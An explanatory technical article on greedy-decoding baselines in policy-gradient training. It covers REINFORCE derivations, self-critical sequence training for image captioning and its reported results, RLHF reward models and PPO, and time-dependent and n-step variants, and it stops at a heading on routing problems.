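# Greedy-decoding baselines in policy-gradient training, from self-critical sequence training to ReMax

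## What is a baseline, and why use the model's own greedy output as one?

In policy-gradient training, a generative model produces text, a scoring rule gives the text a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. These updates are noisy because each one is based on a few random outputs. A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before computing the update. A good baseline removes much of the noise without changing the average update.

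The greedy baseline is the reward that the model being trained receives for the output it produces by choosing the most probable next token at every step. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues at IBM introduced it for models that describe pictures in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (SCST, 2016). Li, Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to large language models in *ReMax* (2023).

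### Sampling and greedy decoding

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output $y$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the distribution $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy, and one complete output is called a rollout. A captioning model fits the same description, with an image in place of the prompt.

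The two basic ways to get a rollout from a policy are sampling and greedy decoding. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, which amounts to drawing exactly from the distribution over whole outputs (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt and parameters always give the same output.

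Greedy decoding often misses the most probable output, because it picks the most probable token at each step and never revises a choice. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with an output of probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the best output starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. For some models this gap can be arbitrarily large, according to *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022).

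Exact search for the most probable output is feasible only in small cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of ten tokens. Greedy decoding computes only 500,000 probabilities to produce one of them. The most probable output is also not necessarily a good one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites a 2019 result from machine translation in which exact search often returned the empty sequence.

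The greedy output is also not a typical sample. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. In 100 tosses, all heads is the single most probable sequence, but its chance of occurring is only about 3 in 100,000, and a typical sequence contains about ten tails. Li and colleagues describe the greedy reward as the mode (the most frequent value) of the reward distribution, which is only loosely true. If the greedy output in the A/B example scored 1 and every other output scored 0, the greedy reward would be 1, but the most frequent reward would be 0, with probability 0.76.

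### The REINFORCE gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward for a prompt, which is the sum over all possible outputs of probability times reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, for the same reason that exact search fails. The reward is also opaque: it arrives as a single number once the output is complete, and the algorithm cannot differentiate it with respect to $\theta$. The log-derivative trick gets round both difficulties. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

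$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a few rollouts give an estimate of it. This estimator is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ points in the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move along it, or backwards if the reward is negative. Because the logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability, whether the token was good or bad.

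REINFORCE has included a baseline from the start. Its name is an acronym, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the full phrase, in which "OR" stands for "offset reinforcement", meaning the reward minus a baseline.

### Why subtracting a baseline is allowed

With a baseline $b$ the estimator becomes $(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The difference $r(x,y) - b$ is the advantage of the sampled output. The subtraction adds a term to the gradient, and the expected value of that term is zero:

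$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The proof requires only that $b$ have the same value for every $y$ the policy might draw, because otherwise $b$ could not move outside the sum in the first line. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly more general condition, which is that a baseline may depend on the prompt and on anything else that is independent of the sampled output given the prompt.

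The greedy reward is a valid baseline because greedy decoding uses only the prompt and the current parameters, so the reward does not depend on the sampled output. This holds even when the sample matches the greedy output. The advantage is then zero, and that rollout contributes nothing to the gradient estimate.

The baseline also depends on $\theta$, since each update can change the greedy output. This does no harm, as Rennie and colleagues remark, because the proof differentiates only the probabilities, not $b$. In practice, the algorithm computes the greedy reward at the current parameters and treats it as a constant. Differentiating it too would be a mistake, because $J(\theta) - b(\theta)$ has a different gradient from $J(\theta)$.

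### Why the reference should belong to the prompt

For example, a policy has two possible outputs, A and B, for each of two prompts, and draws them with equal probability. The rewards for A and B are 11 and 9 on the first prompt and −9 and −11 on the second, so A is better by two points on both. Each prompt has one parameter, the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability of the drawn output is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the update is this gradient times the reward or the advantage.

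| Prompt | Output drawn | Reward | Update from raw reward | Update, prompt's mean reward subtracted | Update, greedy reward subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 11 | +5.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 9 | −4.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | A | −9 | −4.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | B | −11 | +5.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

(The greedy column assumes that greedy decoding breaks the tie in favour of A. With the opposite rule the 0 and the +1 change places.)

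All three ways of computing the update average +0.5 on each prompt, which is the correct gradient and makes A slightly more probable. The raw updates have a standard deviation of 5, ten times the size of the gradient, and half of them point the wrong way. On the second prompt, when the policy samples the better output, the raw update makes that output less probable. Subtracting the prompt's mean reward removes the variation, and subtracting the greedy reward cuts the standard deviation to 0.5. This example favours the greedy baseline, which can add noise with other probabilities.

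A single baseline for all prompts would not have helped, because the average reward over both prompts is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. Reward scales also differ between prompts in real training. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, rewards within one small batch of prompts ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full pass through the data the range was still −8.125 to 7.56. They attribute part of this spread to the prompts, since a request for a short story and a question about a capital city produce quite different distributions of reward.

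The baseline reduces noise in the gradient. For a single prompt, subtracting a constant does not change the spread of the rewards (11 and 9 are as far apart as 1 and −1), as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes in a footnote. But it shrinks the product of the advantage and the log-probability gradient, and the gradient variance is the variance of this product across random samples.

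### The common baselines

Choi and colleagues describe the expected reward for the prompt under the current policy as the standard near-optimal baseline. Its exact value is unknown, so most baselines either estimate it or avoid the need for it.

- A running mean is the average of all rewards so far in training, one number for every prompt.
- A value model, or critic, is a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. It usually comes with PPO, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) pairs one with REINFORCE.
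- The leave-one-out baseline needs $K$ sampled rollouts per prompt and gives each the mean reward of the others: $b_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} r(x, y_i)$.
- The greedy baseline is $b(x) = r(x, \hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$.

The leave-one-out formula excludes a rollout's own reward because the proof requires a baseline that does not depend on that rollout. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, breaks this rule by using the mean of the whole group. By an identity that Lambert gives, the resulting advantages are the leave-one-out ones multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, so this choice of baseline shrinks the expected gradient without changing its direction.

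### RLHF, the reward model and PPO

ReMax is a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, typically human-written, and then train a reward model on human preferences. Finally, they run reinforcement learning, in which the language model, now called the policy, answers prompts and the reward model scores the answers.

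The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which annotators have marked one answer, $y_+$, as better than the other, $y_-$. Training maximises $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. This objective depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 11 and 9 fit a preference exactly as well as scores of −9 and −11, and the objective does not fix the level of the rewards for any given prompt. This is a good reason to expect offsets like those in the table. A baseline from the same reward model and the same prompt cancels them exactly.

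A policy that chases the reward model's score alone tends to drift into incoherent text, so RLHF adds a KL penalty. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The penalty compares the policy with a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

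The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty restrains the policy. REINFORCE still holds even though the reward now depends on $\theta$, because the additional term in the gradient, $-\beta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, has an expected value of zero by the same three-line argument as before.

The usual algorithm for the last stage has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). It reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates and clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities so that no single update moves the policy too far. Its baseline comes from a value model that predicts the eventual reward from every partial output. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the policy adds a token, that token gets an advantage of about 0.4. PPO can thus credit individual tokens, which plain REINFORCE cannot do. However, wrong predictions introduce bias, and the value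 model is a fourth large network in memory next to the policy, the reward model and the reference model. It is comparable in size to the policy and must be trained alongside it, which Choi and colleagues estimate roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

A greedy baseline needs only one more rollout and one more reward-model call per prompt. The rollout needs no gradient computation, and its reward depends on both the prompt and the current policy. A running mean of past rewards adjusts slowly as the policy changes and is the same for every prompt. Rennie and colleagues also chose the greedy baseline because their captioning system used greedy decoding at test time, so a sampled caption received positive weight only if it scored higher than the caption the system would have produced. This argument applies less well to chat models, which mostly sample their replies. For them, the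 reasons to use a greedy baseline are that it takes little extra compute and reduces gradient noise.

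## How does self-critical sequence training work, and what did it show in image captioning?

A typical captioning system of 2016 used a convolutional network to turn a picture into a list of numbers and a recurrent network to generate a sentence from those numbers, one word at a time. Developers trained the system to predict the next word of human captions, but judged it by the quality of whole captions it generated on its own. Self-critical sequence training (SCST) was one attempt to train the system on the measure used to judge it.

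### Human words in training, CIDEr at test time

The standard objective was cross-entropy. For a human caption $w^*_1, \dots, w^*_T$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1})$$

so at every step the model sees the true preceding words and learns to make the true next word more probable. At test time there are no true preceding words, and the model has to continue from its own. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias. The model has only ever continued sentences written by people, so after an early mistake it must continue a kind of sentence it never met in training, and the errors pile up.

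One partial remedy was to sometimes feed the model its own words while keeping the human words as targets. The targets can then stop fitting the sentence the model is writing. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The next target is still the fifth human word, "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

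The other mismatch concerns the score. Researchers scored captions with automatic metrics, and the important one here is CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation). Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh introduced it in *CIDEr* (2014) to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe the picture. The metric breaks a caption into n-grams, or runs of one to four consecutive words. It weights each n-gram by its frequency in the caption times the logarithm of a ratio, the number of pictures in the dataset divided by the number whose human captions contain that n-gram. "Bald eagle" therefore gets a lot of weight, while a common word like "a" gets almost none.

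SCST optimises a variant called CIDEr-D, which *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted for the evaluation server of MSCOCO, a collection of over 100,000 photographs with five human captions each. For n-grams of length $n$, a candidate caption $c$ and $m$ human captions $s_j$, the score is

$$\frac{10}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c) - l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \; \frac{\min\big(g^n(c), g^n(s_j)\big) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

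Here $g^n$ is the vector of n-gram weights, $l$ is caption length and $\sigma$ is 6. The final score averages over the four values of $n$, and captioning papers usually multiply it by 100. The fraction is a cosine similarity, which is high when the same n-grams have large weights in both captions. The exponential penalises captions whose length differs from the reference's, and the minimum stops a caption from scoring higher by repeating a phrase. Vedantam and colleagues added both to guard against gaming, where captions score well but read badly.

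This score has no useful derivative. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves the caption, and therefore the score, unchanged. Occasionally it swaps a word, and the score jumps. REINFORCE avoids the problem because it needs the score but not its derivative.

### MIXER and its learned baseline

Before SCST, Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook used REINFORCE for text generation. Their training never converged in reasonable time when it started from a randomly initialised model, because a random model with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words has almost no chance of writing a sentence that earns a reward.

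Their algorithm, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore starts from a model already trained with cross-entropy and introduces REINFORCE gradually, from the end of the sentence backwards. For a few epochs (passes through the training data), the model samples only the last two or three words of each sentence. REINFORCE trains those words and cross-entropy trains the rest. The sampled part then grows by two or three words at a time until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.

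MIXER's baseline is a linear regression, trained to minimise squared error, that predicts the final reward before each word from the recurrent network's hidden state, which summarises the sentence so far. The baseline differs from word to word, but it uses only earlier words, so it does not bias the update for the next one.

With greedy decoding, MIXER raised BLEU-4, another n-gram metric, from 27.8 to 29.16 on captioning and from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation. On summarisation it raised ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs, from 13.01 to 16.22. Ranzato and colleagues suggested improving the baseline, since poor estimates of the average reward can slow convergence. SCST still uses REINFORCE but drops the regression that estimates the baseline.

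### One SCST update

For one picture, an update goes as follows.

1. The policy samples a caption $w^s$.
2. The policy decodes a caption $\hat{w}$ greedily.
3. CIDEr-D scores both captions against the human ones, which gives $r(w^s)$ and $r(\hat{w})$.
4. The algorithm multiplies the gradient of the sampled caption's log-probability by $r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})$ and updates the parameters.

At each step $t$ the network computes a raw score $s_{t,j}$ for every word $j$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_{t,j} = e^{s_{t,j}} / \sum_k e^{s_{t,k}}$. The log-probability of the sampled word is its own raw score minus $\log \sum_k e^{s_{t,k}}$. Differentiating with respect to $s_{t,j}$ gives $1 - p_{t,j}$ for the sampled word and $-p_{t,j}$ for every other word. If $L$ is the negative of the expected reward, so that training minimises it, the gradient that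 enters the network at step $t$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{t,j}} \approx \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\big(p_{t,j} - \mathbf{1}[j = w^s_t]\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for the sampled word and 0 otherwise. Without the reward factor, this is the cross-entropy gradient with the sampled word in the place of the correct answer, as Ranzato and colleagues point out for REINFORCE in general.

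Suppose the vocabulary has three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy samples the word with probability 0.3. If the sampled caption scores 1.2 and the greedy caption 1.0, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is (1.2 − 1.0) × (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) = (0.10, −0.14, 0.04). Gradient descent therefore raises the sampled word's logit and lowers the other two. If the sampled caption had scored 0.8, gradient descent would lower the sampled word's logit and raise the other two, with most of the increase going to the word that already had probability 0.5. The same score difference multiplies the gradient for every word in the sampled caption, including words that also appear in the greedy caption.

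Rennie and colleagues also pretrained each model with cross-entropy. They kept the version with the best CIDEr on validation data, then ran SCST at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a tenth of the initial rate for cross-entropy. They found MIXER's gradual schedule unnecessary on MSCOCO, where training on whole captions from the start was faster and gave equal or better results, both for SCST and for REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Recomputing the greedy baseline at every word gave no significant gain.

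### How much did the greedy baseline add?

The main experiments used 113,287 MSCOCO pictures for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The simplest model, FC-2K, compresses the whole picture into 2,048 numbers. The strongest single model, Att2all, uses attention to reweight 196 regions of the picture before it generates each word. The table gives CIDEr scores on the test pictures.

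| Training method | FC-2K | Att2all (mean and standard deviation, 4 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 97.9 (best single model) |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 101.9 | 110.4 ± 0.5 |
| REINFORCE, learned baseline | 104.9 | 113.2 ± 0.2 |
| SCST | 106.3 | 113.8 ± 0.3 |

On FC-2K, SCST improved on cross-entropy by 15.4 points. REINFORCE with no baseline gained 11.0 of those, the learned baseline added 3.0, and the greedy baseline added another 1.4. On Att2all, the greedy baseline beat the learned one by only 0.6 points. Rennie and colleagues ran a t-test on that gain and rejected the hypothesis of no difference at the 0.1 level for every metric except ROUGE. This is weak evidence that a greedy baseline beats a learned one, because they used four seeds and a threshold of 0.1 instead of the customary 0.05. The evidence that it beats no baseline is much stronger, since that gap is 3.4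 points and the standard deviations are 0.5 or less.

In the main result, an ensemble combining the predictions of four separately trained attention models raised the best CIDEr score on the MSCOCO evaluation server's leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. The server withholds its test captions from competitors. The 9.8-point gain is a difference between two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of self-critical training.

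In the offline results, an ensemble of four Att2all models had a CIDEr score of 104.7 after cross-entropy training alone, 113.6 after REINFORCE without a baseline, 116.7 with a learned baseline and 117.5 with SCST. All four figures use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial captions at each step, whereas greedy decoding keeps one. About 9 of the 13 points gained came from training on CIDEr without a baseline, and using the greedy baseline instead of the learned one added less than one point.

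The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of baseline. When Rennie and colleagues trained FC-2K on METEOR, a metric that also matches word stems and synonyms, METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9 but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5. Training on BLEU gave the best BLEU and a CIDEr of 94.4. Only training on CIDEr improved all four metrics by a wide margin, so they chose it. Training on CIDEr does not always improve the other metrics, however. *Controllable Video Captioning with POS Sequence Guidance Based on Gated Fusion Network* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) applied SCST to a video captioner, and on one of its two datasets CIDEr rose from 48.7 to 53.4 while BLEU-4 fell from 42.0 to 41.3.

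SCST became the usual way to finish training a captioning model. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) called it the new standard, and Moratelli (2024) still described it as the most widely adopted paradigm. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) tries GRPO in its place.

### Gradient variance and the first epoch

Rennie and colleagues attribute SCST's advantage over the learned baseline to lower gradient variance. For Att2all, averaged over four seeds, SCST's variance was generally lower during training. It was much higher in the first epoch, when most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption.

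Just after cross-entropy training, a policy spreads its probability widely, so a sampled caption tends to contain a few unlikely words and score badly. Greedy decoding avoids those words. If samples average 0.6 and the greedy caption scores 0.9, the typical advantage (the sample's score minus the greedy score) is −0.3, and nearly every update lowers the probability of the sampled caption. A baseline trained by regression to predict the average reward would, once accurate, keep the advantages centred on zero.

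The constant −0.3 does not bias the gradient. Suppose the policy draws a common caption with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the common caption. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.1 for the common caption and −0.9 for the rare one. Multiplying by −0.3 gives −0.03 with probability 0.9 and +0.27 with probability 0.1, which average to zero. The constant therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 and no information about which caption is better.

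The offset shrinks as training goes on and sampled captions score closer to the greedy one. The set-up may also have made the first epoch look worse than it had to. For the Att2all models, Rennie and colleagues stopped cross-entropy training early, at 20 epochs, to get more exploration early in reinforcement learning, and a policy that explores more produces samples that differ more from the greedy caption.

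One way to compute such a variance curve, described by Luo, is to take the saved model at the end of each epoch, compute the gradient for every batch of training data, take the variance of each parameter's gradient across batches, and average over all parameters. Two training methods produce different models after the first epoch, so comparing their curves mixes the effect of the baseline with the effect of the policy. A nearly deterministic policy has low gradient variance with almost any sensible baseline.

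### Sentence fragments and the end-of-sentence token

Optimising a metric also exploits its weak points. In early runs by Rennie and colleagues, much of the gain in CIDEr came from captions that ended in fragments such as "with a" and "and a", even though CIDEr-D already included a length penalty and clipping of repeated phrases.

*Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the same problem, with captions such as "a woman is talking to a". It explains that word pairs like "to a" are common in human captions, so they earn reward. A wrong noun after "to a" would add n-grams that match nothing, and a caption that stops just before the noun avoids that risk while keeping the reward for "to a".

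The fix in both cases was to count the end-of-sentence token as a word when computing the reward. This works because of how CIDEr weights n-grams. Every human caption ends with the token, so the token alone has a weight of log 1, which is zero. But hardly any human caption ends in "a", so the pair "a" plus the end token is rare and carries a large weight. That weight enlarges $\lVert g^n(c) \rVert$ in the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator, so the score falls. A caption that ends properly can match pairs such as "water" plus the end token. Rennie and colleagues write that the change completely resolved the problem.

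"Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning" reports that the advantage must also apply to the first end-of-sentence token the policy samples. Otherwise, nothing rewards the policy for stopping, and captions run on. Words after that token must get no gradient, since decoding discards them.

According to the documentation of *SacreEOS*, a software library that labels which version of SCST a project used, some later captioning projects include the end-of-sequence token and others omit it, and the difference significantly affects both outputs and scores. Omitting the token can add as much as 4.1 points of CIDEr-D through fragments alone. That is several times the gap between a learned and a greedy baseline, so comparing two captioning results means little unless both treat the token the same way.

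### Does SCST force the greedy caption to improve?

Rennie and colleagues claim that SCST does more than reduce variance. Because the baseline is the reward under the test-time decoding method, they write, SCST "is forced to improve the performance of the model" under that method. The intuition is that a sampled caption gets positive weight only if it earns a higher reward than the greedy one, so the policy has to keep improving on its own test-time output.

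Subtracting the greedy caption's reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so from any given policy, SCST takes the same step on average as REINFORCE with a learned baseline or no baseline. All three methods maximize the expected reward of sampled captions, which does not depend on which caption greedy decoding produces.

The greedy caption's score and the expected reward can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a caption starts with A (probability 0.55) or B (0.45). Every caption that starts with A scores 0.2. After B, one bad continuation has probability 0.4 and scores 0, and six good ones each have probability 0.1 and score 1. The greedy caption starts with A and scores 0.2, and the expected reward is 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.38.

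If each choice has its own softmax score, one exact gradient step of size 2 raises the expected reward to 0.45 and the probability of B to 0.55. The probability of the bad continuation falls only to 0.34, so it is still the most probable one after B. The greedy caption is now B followed by the bad continuation, which scores 0. SCST would take the same step on average. Further training would correct the greedy caption, since the good continuations keep becoming more probable relative to the bad one, but the greedy baseline does not prevent the drop to 0.

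In practice the greedy caption did improve, by 15.4 points on FC-2K. A better explanation is that the policy's entropy fell, meaning that it spread its probability less widely. The expected reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the best-scoring captions, so successful REINFORCE training tends to concentrate the policy. Once most samples are identical or nearly identical to the greedy caption, raising their reward amounts to raising the greedy caption's reward.

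Rennie and colleagues plotted the entropy of the word probabilities during training, and the log-probabilities printed beside their example captions show roughly how much these probabilities changed. For a test picture of a bird over water, an ensemble of attention models trained with cross-entropy gave its top caption, "a white bird flying over a body of water", an average log-probability of −0.455 per word, which corresponds to a typical word probability of 0.63. After SCST, the same caption had an average of −0.025, or a typical probability of 0.98. The probability of the whole nine-word caption rose from about 2% to about 80%. The typical word probability rose more for an odd picture of a boat stranded in a street, from 0.29 to 0.82, although SCST also changed which caption came top. These pictures were chosen as illustrations, but the top caption's probability rose in all their examples.

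Concentration of probability on one caption would also explain the beam search results. If one caption has more than half of the total probability, each of its words must have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding finds it and beam search cannot find a more probable caption. The table gives CIDEr scores for the best single models.

| Model and training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Gain |
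|---|---|---|---|
| FC-2K, cross-entropy | 90.9 | 94.0 | 3.1 |
| FC-2K, SCST | 106.3 | 106.3 | 0.0 |
| Att2in, cross-entropy | 99.0 | 101.3 | 2.3 |
| Att2in, SCST | 111.3 | 111.4 | 0.1 |
| Att2all, cross-entropy | 97.9 | 99.4 | 1.5 |
| Att2all, REINFORCE without baseline | 110.2 | 110.5 | 0.3 |
| Att2all, learned baseline | 112.9 | 113.0 | 0.1 |
| Att2all, SCST | 113.7 | 114.0 | 0.3 |

(Att2in is an attention model that feeds the picture into fewer parts of the recurrent network than Att2all does.)

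Reinforcement learning on CIDEr shrank the gain from beam search to 0.3 points or less with all three methods, whichever baseline they used. If the greedy baseline were what tuned a model for greedy decoding, the gain should have shrunk after SCST but not after the other two methods.

The pattern may not hold for every task. Rennie and colleagues cite the MIXER paper by Ranzato and colleagues as also finding little benefit from beam search, but that paper reports that beam search always improved performance, including MIXER's, by an amount that depended on the task. Ranzato and colleagues used smaller models and trained with BLEU and ROUGE as rewards, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

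The greedy baseline can still affect the result through gradient noise. Training uses a limited number of samples, and a less noisy gradient makes more progress in the same number of updates. When a sample matches the greedy caption, its update is exactly zero, so SCST's noise dies away as the policy concentrates, whereas an imperfect regression baseline keeps adding some. This benefit comes from lower variance and does not depend on matching the baseline to the test-time decoder. Luo later got better captions, tested with beam search, from a baseline that averages the rewards of other samples and uses no greedy caption.

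Concentrating probability on a few captions is a drawback when a user wants several different captions for one picture. *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (2020) compared captioners trained with cross-entropy and with reinforcement learning. At the normal sampling temperature, the model trained with reinforcement learning gave more accurate captions but with little diversity, unlike the cross-entropy model. Raising the temperature, which flattens the word probabilities before sampling, restored some diversity. But in every setting tested, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a worse trade-off between diversity and accuracy than the cross-entropy model.

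## How was the greedy baseline varied, and where else was it used?

Standard SCST gives every word of a sampled caption the same advantage, so one bad word can lower the probability of the good ones too. Some researchers therefore tried to assign credit more finely. Others changed which policy produces the greedy output, or combined the self-critical loss with ordinary likelihood training.

### Greedy completions for each word

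Rennie and colleagues proposed two refinements of their own method. Let $c_t$ be the score of a caption that keeps the sampled words before position $t$ and finishes greedily:

$$c_t = r(w^s_1, \dots, w^s_{t-1}, \hat{w}_t, \dots, \hat{w}_T)$$

Then $c_1$ is the ordinary greedy baseline, and $c_{T+1}$ is the score of the complete sampled caption, $r(w^s)$. Time-dependent SCST gives the word at position $t$ the advantage

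$$r(w^s) - c_t$$

"True SCST" also replaces the end of the sampled caption. It keeps $n$ sampled words after position $t$, finishes greedily, and uses the score of that caption as the reward:

$$c_{t+n+1} - c_t$$

Time-dependent SCST is unbiased. Its baseline $c_t$ depends on the words before position $t$ but not on the word at $t$, so the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged applies to each word separately. True SCST has less variance, since fewer random words affect each score, but it is biased because the reward is no longer that of the caption the policy sampled.

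The bias can reverse an update. In the earlier example, B is the better first word, with an average score of 0.6 against 0.2 for A, but greedy decoding follows B with the continuation that scores 0. True SCST with $n = 0$ therefore gives B an advantage of 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the update makes B less probable. Time-dependent SCST gives B an advantage of 0.8 with probability 0.6 and −0.2 with probability 0.4, an average of +0.4.

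For a caption of $T$ words, time-dependent SCST needs $T$ greedy decodings, while basic SCST needs one. The completion from position $t$ has $T - t + 1$ words if the caption keeps its length, so the completions total $T(T+1)/2$ words. For a ten-word caption, that is 55 words, compared with 10 for basic SCST. True SCST uses the same completions, so it needs no extra decodings. An implementation can skip the decoding at $t+1$ when the sampled word at $t$ is the greedy choice, because $c_{t+1}$ then equals $c_t$.

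On MSCOCO, Rennie and colleagues found no significant gain from either method. They also tried and failed to learn a correction to the greedy baseline. They still expected the refinements to matter on other tasks.

### Gains from n-step training

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, reached a more favourable result with nearly the same idea. In captioning, the reward comes only at the end, and adding a word has no random consequences, so the expected reward just before the policy picks word $t$ equals the expected reward just after it picked word $t-1$. The advantage of a word is therefore the change in expected reward that it causes, which can be estimated without training a value model. Gao and colleagues estimated the expected reward from either one greedy completion or the mean score of five sampled completions.

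With greedy completions, their one-step advantage is $c_{t+1} - c_t$, which is True SCST with $n = 0$. Their $n$-step version splits the caption into blocks of $n$ words and gives every word in a block the change in score over that block. If one block covers the whole caption, this is ordinary SCST.

The table shows an invented four-word caption. The complete sampled caption scores 0.9, and its first and fourth words are the greedy choices.

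| Word | Greedy completion before this word, $c_t$ | SCST | Time-dependent SCST | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

SCST penalises all four words equally. The one-step method puts the blame on word 2 and rewards word 3 for partly repairing the damage.

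Gao and colleagues trained the Att2in model on MSCOCO and tested it with greedy decoding.

| Training method | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 102.1 |
| SCST | 112.7 |
| Sampled completions with a learned baseline | 113.9 |
| One-step, greedy completions | 115.1 |
| Two-step, greedy completions | 114.6 |
| Four-step, greedy completions | 114.5 |
| One-step, then two-step, greedy completions | 115.2 |
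| One-step, five sampled completions | 115.4 |

The one-step method beat SCST by 2.4 points. The table gives one score per method with no spread, but the gap is several times the standard deviation between seeds in the SCST experiments (0.2 to 0.5), so it is probably not due to chance. The differences between step sizes are too small to rank them. Gao and colleagues argue that intermediate steps work best with greedy completions, because the change in score over a longer block is easier to distinguish from noise. The BLEU-4 scores slightly support this (34.8 for two-step against 34.5 for one-step), but the scores on CIDEr, the metric they trained on, do not.

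It is unclear why Gao and colleagues found a gain where Rennie and colleagues found none. One difference is that Gao and colleagues counted the end-of-sentence token only when they scored the last advantage in each caption, so their one-step model optimised a slightly different reward from SCST. Their training curves also compare methods by number of updates, but a one-step update needs up to one extra decoding per word, or five with sampled completions. SCST could have used that compute for more samples.

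### A frozen greedy policy for routing problems

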